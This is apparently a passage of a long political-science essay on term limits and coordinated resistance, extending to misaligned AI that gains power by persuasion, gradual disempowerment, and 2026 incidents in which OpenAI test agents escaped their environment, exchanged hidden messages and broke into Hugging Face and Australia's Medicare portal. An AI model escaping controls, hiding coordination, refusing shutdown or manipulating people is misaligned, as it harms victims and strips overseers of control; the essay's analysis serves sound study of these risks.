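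Reducing what the president gains by moving the line may work better. Ginsburg and colleagues mention Bolivia's 1880 constitution, which applied any change in the presidential term only to later presidents. Dixon and Landau argue in *Constitutional End Games* (2020) that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a limit that lets them return after a break. A president who expects to come back has less to lose by leaving, and rivals have time to grow stronger while he is away.

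But a president can also keep power while obeying the exact words of a term limit. Russia's constitution required Putin to leave the presidency in 2008, so he became prime minister while his ally Dmitry Medvedev served as president. In 2024 Togo adopted a new constitution that moved most executive power from the president to a head of government with no term limit. Faure Gnassingbé, president since 2005, took the new post in 2025.

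The US Constitution bars anyone from being "elected" president more than twice. Mulholland notes that statements by Donald Trump and the sale of "Trump 2028" merchandise have revived debate about what this wording leaves open. Michael McConnell, a legal scholar quoted in The Bulwark, concedes that a former president could in theory be elected vice president and take over when the new president resigned, but he thinks it won't happen. Other lawyers think a separate amendment on who may be vice president already forbids it. If someone tried it, citizens who had expected only to count election wins would have to judge a disagreement between lawyers.

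These workarounds are risky for the ruler. Installing a controllable successor failed in four of the six cases Versteeg and colleagues counted. But even a limit that nobody can get around restricts only how long someone holds an office, so it does not stop a president in his first year from dismissing a judge.

### When to raise the alarm

The events of May 2021 in El Salvador arguably mattered more than the 2024 election, because they left no independent court to enforce the term limit. By the time Bukele sought a second term, it was too late for people who had waited for that to act. But anyone who called for a general strike in May 2021 would have been asking a country that mostly liked him to act on a prediction that he would seek a second term.

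*Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) studies how this choice divides people who want to defend democracy. Those it calls alarmists see an imminent threat and favour extraordinary methods such as boycotts or general strikes. Cautioners want to keep to normal opposition until they have better evidence. Strategic alarmists believe the threat is real but avoid the most disruptive methods, usually because they doubt the public would follow.

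All three groups appeared in Turkey before the 2010 referendum on Erdoğan's constitutional changes. The government put 26 amendments to a single vote, and most were uncontroversial reforms. Cautioners supported the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes." Alarmists thought the few amendments on judges could do irreversible damage. Some strategic alarmists distrusted the government but still voted yes, hoping to keep it on a democratic path.

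Turkey's later history favours those who raised the alarm. The main argument for early warning is that each step makes the next easier and resistance harder. Somer and McCoy also find that only four of the 25 backsliding countries they studied have regained their original level of democracy, and only Sri Lanka has kept it for more than five years. Recovery is clearly hard, but these cases don't show that earlier alarm would have helped.

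Much of their case for restraint comes from Venezuela. Between 2002 and 2003, opponents of Hugo Chávez tried a coup, a general strike and mass protests, but none of these removed him for good. In 2004 they denounced a recall referendum as fraudulent, then struggled to get their own supporters to vote in local elections. They boycotted the 2005 legislative elections, which left Chávez's side in full control of the legislature. In 2015 they ran a united campaign and won a legislative supermajority.

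Citizens may also discount warnings from opposition politicians, because those politicians want the ruler's job. A visible shock can unite people when argument has failed. In March 2025, US Democrats split over whether to force a government shutdown in response to the Trump administration's actions. In January 2026, after immigration officers had killed two American citizens in Minneapolis, Democrats quickly united behind the threat of a partial shutdown.

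Somer and McCoy suggest that agreeing about the threat may matter even more than being right about it. That makes sense if resistance depends on numbers, but people can also unite behind a false alarm. In Honduras in 2009, Congress, the Supreme Court and the army all opposed President Manuel Zelaya's plan for a referendum, which they took as a first step toward his re-election. Zelaya had pointed out that he could not benefit, because voters would choose his successor on the same day as any vote on a new constitution. Whatever he intended, his opponents acted to protect the term limit through a coup, in which soldiers flew him out of the country.

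### The Democrat's Dilemma

Officials deciding whether to enforce the rules against a politician face a similar choice, which Ingham calls the Democrat's Dilemma. In his example, a prosecutor has to decide whether to charge a candidate who may have illegally threatened an election official. If she does nothing, others may try the same thing. If she brings charges, many people who can't judge the evidence will conclude that she is persecuting an opponent and that everyone who supports her is willing to see the law abused.

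Whether she should bring charges depends on how much they would deter later attempts at subversion and how much they would damage citizens' trust in each other. To use invented numbers, suppose that without charges there is a 40 percent chance that someone will try to subvert a later election, and that citizens would trust each other enough to defeat 80 percent of such attempts. The chance of a successful subversion is then 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 percent. If charges halve the chance of an attempt but damage trust so much that citizens would defeat only half of attempts, the chance of a successful subversion is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent, so she should hold back. If citizens would still defeat 70 percent, the chance is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent, and she should bring charges.

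Ingham accepts that someone who knew these quantities and cared only about preserving democracy could in principle solve the dilemma, but real prosecutors don't know them. He also discusses the political scientist Andreas Schedler's advice that democrats answer violations through normal democratic channels rather than by breaking norms themselves. This advice helps when people agree that a violation has occurred, but when they disagree, even an ordinary prosecution can look like an attack.

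An intact term limit makes this choice easier, because an official only has to count terms to see that a third-term candidate is ineligible. In the worst case, an official has no option that almost everyone would accept as legitimate. Bolivia's electoral tribunal was close to that position in December 2018. It put Morales on the ballot in defiance of the referendum, but rejecting him would have defied the country's highest constitutional court.

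## Whether an AI that gains power by persuasion would cross a line

So far the power holder has always been a person or a party, and citizens have known whom they would be resisting. Some researchers worry that people could also lose power to artificial intelligence, perhaps without anybody seizing it. The hardest case for the coordination theory is a persuading AI, a misaligned system that gains power mainly by changing what people believe and want, not by force or hacking. A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Nobody has shown that a persuading AI exists. If one did exist, people might gladly give it power, and it might never commit the kind of violation that prompts them to resist together.

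### Where the scenario comes from

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) starts from a prediction that software will one day find the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. He worries that political and religious movements would use such tools on outsiders and on their own members, leaving society worse at noticing its problems. But he calls the post speculation, and he expects the tools to improve slowly and defences to improve too, so that public reasoning gets worse but not massively worse.

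In the discussion of the post, one participant described a very persuasive AI that takes over the world by getting people to do its bidding. Its soldiers, managers and scientists are all human, so the takeover looks like one group of people conquering the rest. Another participant doubted that an AI could win people over to a goal as strange as making paperclips, because rivals would offer ideas that people like better. If that is right, a persuading AI would have to give people much of what they wanted, at least at first, so they would have less reason to object.

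*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that requires no plot. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials. If AI systems did most of this work, governments would lose that reason to listen, much as states funded by oil revenue often answer less to their citizens. Elections might continue while politicians increasingly asked AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. This danger differs from an AI that gains power by persuasion, because each system could be doing what its users asked, but in both cases there is no moment when power is seized. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes gradual loss of control as a risk without a single agent or a "single defining event".

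Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and historical comparisons, but they have no case of a society that lost control this way. Their argument also depends on AI becoming able to replace people in almost every kind of work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that the scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. A recession or a public backlash might interrupt that progress.

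*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that people could use AI to seize power. A head of state or of an AI company could have AI systems do work that now takes thousands of soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse an illegal order. Someone could also make AI systems secretly loyal to one person. Some of the routes to power it describes erode democracy slowly, but others end in an open seizure, which people would recognise as easily as Koreans recognised martial law. This is also a forecast, though coups have happened hundreds of times. A coup with AI soldiers would still give citizens a clear signal, but they would not have the help of reluctant troops, as they did in Seoul.

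### Five possible violations

An act works best as a bright line if it clearly either happened or didn't, it has a date, it happens in public, and almost everyone interprets it the same way. The table applies these tests to five acts that might mark an AI system's rise to power.

| Act | Yes or no? | Dated? | Public? | Read the same way by all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system refuses to shut down | Usually | Yes | Only if the operator reports it | Mostly |
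| It enters computers without permission | Usually | Yes | Only if the victim or developer reports it | Mostly |
| It deceives people and conceals it | Often unclear | Rarely | No | No |
| People delegate decisions to it | No | No | In part | No |
| Laws grant it authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Refusing shutdown comes close to passing all four. If engineers order a system to stop and it keeps running, they can record the minute it happened, and nobody needs technical training to see why it matters. Some people might blame a software fault, but a rule could cover any failure to stop regardless of cause, just as Schelling's parents could insist on dry feet without asking why their child went into the water.

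Unauthorised access also makes a good bright line, because the owner of a computer system can usually say who had permission to use it. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), a group of national leaders said in September 2026 that AI systems had recently gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Their statement called for control of the most advanced AI.

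An AI that gains power by persuasion may have little need to refuse shutdown or break into systems. People who are happy with an AI don't try to shut it down, and officials who trust it can give it access themselves. A warning system that detects only refusals and break-ins would be useful against many other dangers but could miss this one.

Concealed deception is more likely to be part of a persuading AI's rise, but it is a much worse bright line. There is no public event while it stays hidden, and once it comes out, people may still disagree about whether it counts as deception. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes how some researchers define AI deception as any output that is false or creates false beliefs, to avoid deciding whether the system intended to mislead. Others want a definition that includes beliefs and intentions.

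Suppose a chatbot tells Maria that a housing bill will lower her rent, and her rent goes up. Under the broad definition, the chatbot deceived her even if it made an honest forecasting error. The narrow definition requires intent, so she first has to decide whether a computer program can intend anything. Citizens face a similar problem when they have to guess why a prosecutor charged one politician and not another.

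### Power that people give away

Delegation is harder still to treat as a violation, because each decision to delegate can be sensible and legal. A town council might ask an AI system to check its budget for mistakes, then have it write the first draft the next year. If the drafts are good, councillors might make fewer changes each time and, after six years, approve the budget without reading it closely. They would still vote and could reject the draft, but none of them could write a budget without help, and they would never have voted to become this dependent on the system.

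If councillors in a thousand towns separately hand their work to an AI, most citizens will know little about what has happened outside their own town. Opponents also have no ruler to blame, since the councillors gave up the work voluntarily. Few laws limit how closely an official may follow advice, so there is usually no clear legal line to cross.

A law that grants an AI system authority is the opposite case. Parliament votes on a known day, the text is public, and everyone can check whether it passed, so what happened and when are as clear as in a coup. But if parliament has the right to pass the law, people who agree about every fact can still disagree about whether anything is wrong.

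A small early example came in September 2025, when Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. He said it would make government contracts free of corruption, while opponents called the appointment unconstitutional. The presidential decree kept a person accountable by making Rama responsible for the virtual minister. A citizen tired of bribery could welcome Diella for the same reason many Hungarians welcomed a smaller parliament.

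Such measures could easily become actions of uncertain legitimacy and cause the loss of trust that Ingham fears. A persuading AI might make that loss worse, because the fear of persuasion could divide even people the AI had not persuaded. If Maria objects to a new law and Tomás supports it, she may suspect that a chatbot talked him into it. She would then doubt that she could count on him later, even if he had never discussed the law with a chatbot and would join her if someone cancelled an election.

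### Millions of separate conversations

An AI that gains power by persuasion might never give people a public signal, because it could do most of its persuading in separate conversations. Each user sees only what the system told her, like Fearon's citizens who see only their own share. Even a user who notices something is wrong can't tell how many others have noticed.

Ova (2026) makes a related argument in *Crisis without Collapse*. In his model, when personalised news feeds replace public signals such as single-channel broadcasts, there is no longer an equilibrium in which people revolt together, unless the system they oppose is already extremely weak.

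The example of the 100 citizens, who each need to be 75 percent sure of success before they join, shows why. Suppose all 100 object, but each has only her own slightly inaccurate impression of the ruler's strength. Each joins if the ruler seems weak enough to her.

A citizen whose impression leaves her exactly undecided can't tell whether most of the others have more or less encouraging impressions than hers, so any turnout from nobody to everybody seems about equally likely to her. If it takes 60 people to win, she thinks the chance of success is about 40 percent, so she stays home. She would be 75 percent sure only if 25 people were enough. With private impressions alone, the citizens therefore revolt only against a ruler so weak that a quarter of them could remove him. After a public signal, they could coordinate against a much stronger one.

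Ova, an independent researcher, wrote his preprint about why capitalism has survived its crises. He derives this result from a model and does not measure how feeds affect protest. People with personalised feeds still share some public events, such as elections, and South Koreans used a livestream to gather a crowd within an hour. Separate conversations make coordination harder, but they would prevent it only if they replaced nearly all the events that people watch together.

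Persuasion also reduces the number of people who want to resist, and a public signal can't fix that. Suppose 70 of the 100 citizens object to giving a system control over the courts, and 60 are enough to stop it. If the system changes the minds of 15, only 55 still object. A televised announcement would then show the remaining opponents that they are too few, like Gabon's democrats who watched their neighbours celebrate.

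A system might not need to persuade the public. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post, argues that the leaders of AI companies would be the first and most obvious targets, and that a system able to persuade them would not need extraordinary powers over everyone else. These leaders decide how much authority their systems get, and they are inclined to think well of something they helped create. If a chief executive lets a system approve its own budget, the public may never hear of it.

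But a few leaders can also check each other more easily than a crowd can, as Myerson's captains do. A director who thinks the chief executive has come to trust the AI too much can call the other directors, and they can overrule him the same day. This protection depends on the directors getting some of their information from people, rather than all of it from the same AI system.

### How persuasive AI is now

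The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (June 2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

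AI changed opinions more than any group of people did, even though the best human persuaders could win £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, also chose which policies to argue about and averaged eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
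| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who at first opposed the policy, 48 percent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to the various groups of people.

AI seems to have beaten the human debaters by writing more. It replied almost instantly with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

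Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was also almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. People who are deceived may therefore be unable to raise the alarm. To detect the deception, someone would have to check many conversations against the facts.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

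These effects mostly faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

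An AI that relies on persuasion would therefore probably have to continue talking to people to keep their support. It might have the opportunity, since hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations strengthen the first effect, only restore it, or make people tired of listening.

These results fall far short of showing that an AI could gain power by persuasion. The participants were paid volunteers who agreed to a conversation with a stranger, and most people don't give political messages 14 minutes of their attention. Effects in surveys can also shrink or vanish in real elections, as Incerti found for information about corruption. A rival campaign could use AI to argue the other side. And someone who moves 13 points toward a housing policy has not agreed to let an AI system run the housing ministry, let alone to let it stay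 in charge against her will.

The experiments do make one part of the scenario more believable, because they show that AI can already persuade better than skilled people, at least in text. But the first to gain power this way may well be humans. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power could go to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that build them and decide which positions they will argue for. People would then face a more familiar kind of opponent, an identifiable person or company.

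### When people ask for the power back

Opinions change for many reasons besides conversation, such as rising prices, a scandal, or a new generation that wants something else. People can take back power that depends on their approval, so an AI that meant to keep such power for good would need some way to hold it after they stopped approving.

Suppose a parliament lets an AI system set electricity prices. For six years people are pleased with the results. In the seventh year bills double, and parliament votes to give the job back to a human regulator. If the system hands over control, people have suffered a bad year but have not permanently lost political power. If it keeps setting prices, or the company that runs it refuses to disconnect it, everyone can see that the system or the company has defied parliament.

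An AI's refusal to give back power when asked would be much like cancelling an election. People could tell whether it had happened and on what date, and the whole country would hear of it together. Even people who had disagreed for years about the system's merits could agree that it had no right to stay in power. As with Fearon's ruler who loses an election and stays, citizens would only need to know that they had asked for the power back and had not got it. They could recognize this without knowing what went wrong inside the system or whether it had ever deceived them.

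This is the best reason to think an AI that gains power by persuasion would eventually cross a line. It also suggests how to write laws that delegate power. When a grant of authority has no end date, people have no particular occasion to ask for it back, and each critic can wait for someone else to raise the matter. If the grant expires on 1 March every second year unless parliament renews it, everyone knows in advance when to pay attention.

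Term limits show how such a rule could fail. Parliament might abolish the expiry date before it arrives, or a court might reinterpret it. A law might require a two-thirds vote to withdraw authority that a bare majority had granted. Most simply, the system might persuade people to renew its authority every time, so it would never have to refuse to give up power. El Salvador's voters re-elected Bukele by a huge margin, so a line that applies only when people change their minds would not have stopped him.

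When an AI gains power by persuasion, it is hard to say whether people have lost any. Perhaps they haven't if they keep renewing its authority because it serves them well. If they renew it because the AI has misled them for years, they have lost something important, but no public event reveals the loss.

People may also ask for power back too late. Kulveit and colleagues argue that protest works partly because the state needs people's cooperation, and that a state run largely by AI could do without it and could put down unrest before it grew. In the example of the 100 citizens, suppose that after a decade of delegation a system refuses to give up power, and 85 people object, all knowing that the others object too. But the officials and soldiers who might once have refused to carry out its orders are gone, and it would now take 95 people to stop it. The protest fails even though the line was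 clear, as it did in Myanmar.

How much the number rises would depend on which jobs people still do. Oil revenue made Iran's monarchy less dependent on taxpayers, but it still needed oil workers, whose strikes in late 1978 helped bring it down. A government that relied on AI would depend on the people who kept the data centres running. It would be safe from a strike only if machines did that work too, which is a much stronger assumption than that AI can write laws or set prices.

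People might also be unable to take power back even if nobody refuses to return it. For example, parliament could vote to restore the human regulator, and the system could hand over control that afternoon. But if the engineers who used to do the job have retired and the new staff make expensive mistakes, parliament might ask the system to resume within a month. No one would have defied parliament or broken a law. Practice handovers, such as having people run the electricity market by themselves for one week a year, could show whether people are still able to do the job. They would also show whether the system gives up control, while a refusal would still be fairly easy to deal with.

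### What existing rules cover

The European Union has banned some kinds of AI manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 of its AI Act covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

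A regulator can investigate a company on these grounds, and the fines are large enough to matter. But an ordinary citizen can't easily tell whether a conversation has appreciably impaired her judgement, or what she would have decided without it. The European Commission's guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. A chatbot that gave voters dozens of mostly accurate claims in favour of a policy would probably be legal, even if it changed more minds than a champion debater.

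Article 5 also requires harm traceable to the technique. If a million people each become slightly more willing to trust AI systems with public decisions, perhaps none of them suffers significant harm on any particular day. The Act lets regulators count harm to groups as well as individuals, but they would still have to show that persuasion caused it.

Simpler rules are possible. An explainer published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives examples of AI uses that governments could forbid outright, including impersonating people and running critical infrastructure without human oversight. A transcript would show whether a chatbot had claimed to be human. But an AI could obey that rule and still persuade people, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. A ban on unsupervised control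 of infrastructure would address power more directly, though people could disagree about whether an official who approves every recommendation is providing oversight.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which scientists, former politicians and others launched in September 2025, lists large-scale manipulation among the dangers of AI. It asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. It does not specify the lines, but its organisers have suggested examples, including a ban on systems that people could not immediately switch off after losing control of them. Such a ban would cover an AI's refusal to shut down but not the years of persuasion that might come before it.

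Governments have been slow to fill the gap. The statement that 22 political leaders endorsed in September 2026 proposes that countries meet when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. But Hindustan Times reports that it isn't binding and doesn't specify the thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. At the United Nations that week, President Trump said his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

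On 23 November, five weeks before the Call's deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. Participants at the Barbados summit where he spoke also called for an international initiative to keep the most advanced AI under human control. Nearly everyone can support human control in general, but drawing a bright line would require specifying what counts as losing it.

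### Who would see a breach

A ruler who cancels an election has to let the voters know. If an AI system inside a company refused to shut down, a few engineers would know first, then managers with a commercial reason to keep quiet. The public would find out only if the company, a regulator or an employee spoke up. Even then, people might wonder whether a rival was exaggerating or the company was playing down what had happened.

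Guterres wants more openness about serious incidents and near misses, and credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems. Independent evaluators could do what Hyde and Marinov hope election observers will do, which is to publicize what only a few insiders know, so that everyone knows others have heard it too. Like election observers, they would need citizens' trust, and companies could look for friendlier evaluators.

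Evaluators would also need something definite to report. An outside body can more easily report that a system failed to stop when its operators told it to than identify the day when a population became too dependent on advice.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the change instead. Researchers could track, for example, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, or the share of widely read material that people still write. If a national statistics office published such figures every year, scattered users would all see the overall change on the same day.

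Even if the share of new laws drafted by AI systems were published, people who disliked its growth might have no obvious point at which to resist. If it rose from 20 percent to 26 and then to 31, they would be in the same position as people watching a ruling party fill a court one judge at a time. Legislators could create a clear line by agreeing in advance to stop using the systems at 50 percent until voters approved their use in a referendum. They would have to agree to this while most of them still wanted to be able to stop.

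## How people reacted when AI agents broke visible limits in 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, often by running other software. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, entered other organisations' computers without permission. Almost everyone agrees that this is wrong, so the incidents are a rough test of whether clear violations by AI systems help people act together. If such violations do, people who usually disagree should have responded together once they all knew about a breach.

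### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems and took login credentials and some private data.

The public first heard of the attack on 16 July, through Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had reported the attack to law enforcement and worked out that AI agents had broken in, but it didn't know whose model they used. Readers therefore could not yet hold anyone to account.

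OpenAI also didn't know at first that the attackers were its own agents. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on 19 July led it to investigate, and the next day it found evidence that its agents were responsible. It admitted this publicly on 21 July.

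Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. When the company dealt with a related security problem on 5 July, the leaders in charge did not know about the messages or did not see why they mattered, and testing soon resumed. The discovery was a private signal within the company, so even colleagues did not respond jointly.

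OpenAI switched off the model that had led the attack. On 18 August it said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also announced stricter safety rules, including more isolated test environments and closer monitoring. These steps are weak evidence about whether people can resist together, because OpenAI owned the agents and could stop them without anyone's help.

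On 26 August OpenAI published its full report. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published an independent report the same day. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged about 70,000 messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Two weeks later, on 9 September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models. That week Bernie Sanders, an independent, announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

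Politicians who rarely agree had reacted to the same event, as the coordination theory predicts. But Hawley opened his investigation seven weeks after OpenAI's admission, which suggests that the admission alone was not enough to prompt it. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that his letter cited the independent report's findings on how the agents had coordinated. METR and Redwood may have helped in the way that independent election observers can.

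On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused both companies of caring more about competition than safety. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that lawmakers were also responding to him.

OpenAI also partly controlled what the outside investigators could find. It asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, so they could not establish when the company first knew its agents were misbehaving. METR took no payment for the work, but Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted important details about the main model.

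### The breach of Medicare in Australia

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

Nobody seems to have noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI discovered it when the later Hugging Face attack prompted a review of old tests, and its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August.

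OpenAI waited until 10 September to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, and then emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the government's response, using emails and text messages that the government released in November. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare opened the email the next day, confirmed the problem on 15 September and rated its impact as low. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about it on 19 September, and he told the public on 24 September.

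| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learns its agents did it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Victim learns of the breach | By 16 July | 10–11 September |
| Public learns of the breach | 16 July | 24 September |
| Public learns whose agents did it | 21 July | 24 September |
| Legislators demand answers | By 9 September | By 27 September |

Albanese called the breach "unacceptable", and the response to his announcement was quick. By 27 September the head of a Senate inquiry had asked the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, to appear before it. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a separate parliamentary committee in Sydney.

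Australia may have reacted faster than the US Senate partly because several inquiries into AI were already under way. Medicare is also a trusted national institution, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) points out, while many Americans had probably never heard of Hugging Face.

### Who decided when people found out

The Medicare breach stayed secret for 98 days, and Kwon apologized 12 days after it became public, so the response followed the disclosure rather than the breach itself. Unlike coup plotters, the OpenAI agents had no need to announce themselves, so their violations became common knowledge only when someone chose to publish them.

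For nearly a month after recording the Medicare breach, OpenAI alone decided whether to disclose it. Kwon told an Australian inquiry that the company wanted to understand the facts before contacting the victims. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The government kept the breach from the public for another two weeks. One official wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Some delay was reasonable while technicians secured the portal, but a company and a government can both have reasons to avoid an embarrassing story.

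Hugging Face detected the breach and told the public within days, so OpenAI controlled only how soon people learned who was responsible. A victim that can detect a breach is therefore a useful check on a company that might prefer to keep it quiet.

By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. Most of these incidents did not become national controversies. If their details were public, researchers could compare similar breaches that received different amounts of publicity. But the less publicised incidents may also have been less serious, so researchers would need to account for the harm each one caused.

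Kwon said OpenAI would now notify victims at once, even before it understood what had happened. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, the company had just reported another breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. Reporting was still voluntary, but the Australian government was considering a law to make it mandatory, which OpenAI said it would welcome. Such a law could require companies to tell the authorities, but citizens would get a public signal only if the authorities then published the report.

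### Competitors who wanted to slow down together

The breaches also gave AI companies a reason to slow down, but each had to worry that its rivals would overtake it. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission. In mid-August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Siegler noted that the AI companies, unlike the drivers, had no formal agreement to do this.

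On 12 September Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies coordinate the pace of progress and let outside evaluators work inside them, and that governments cooperate too. Altman agreed within hours. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, also supported the general idea. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

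They may have been like conditional defenders, each willing to slow down once the others were. But they could also have agreed in public while each still planned to race. To see the difference, suppose two companies each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if neither does, and a company that slows down alone gets 0.

If racing ahead of a cautious rival is worth 2, each company does better by slowing down if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to slow down too. Amodei's essay and Altman's reply could then be enough to persuade both companies to slow down. If racing ahead is worth 4, each company does better by racing no matter what the other does, so no public statement would persuade it to slow down.

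Amodei seems to have doubted that statements would be enough. In a second essay, on 30 November, he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Companies may also be unable to make a binding deal on their own. UA.News reports, in the Chinese edition of an article on the proposals, that competitors who agree to slow down together could be accused of running a cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

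On 29 September leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House promising internal controls and outside audits. It was voluntary and had no legal force. The next day an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer law, was investigating the industry. But the investigation had reportedly begun before OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, so the admission can't have caused it.

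In September an OpenAI model got around safeguards and reached the internet without permission. In response, the company paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. OpenAI said the pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The pause is better evidence of a response to a violation than the essays are, although only one company had to act.

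### Refusals and events since October

By mid-September President Trump had rejected calls for guardrails on AI, saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His administration also worried about losing ground to China. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed that the industry should slow down. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use to train their models, so a slowdown could reduce its orders.

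David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. He argued that large companies could afford to comply but startups could not. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the proposals had been received coolly outside Anthropic.

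These critics presumably knew about the breaches. They disagreed about what to do, so more publicity would not necessarily have persuaded them to join a common response. Some may have thought slowing down was worse than accepting the risk, just as some voters tolerate a leader's violations because they dislike the alternative.

On 30 November the companies tried again. Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments and independent audits, and to let the government stop the training or release of dangerous models. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human abilities, but did not say what should happen to a company that broke them.

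Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, though smaller research projects continued. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, so it doesn't count as a direct response to a violation, though the year's breaches may have influenced it.

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) says the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay had produced "no new laws, no real enforcement", though that is a short time to pass a law. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely. Australia was also preparing AI laws for 2027, but it had begun before Albanese announced the breach.

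### Few comparable reactions to persuasion

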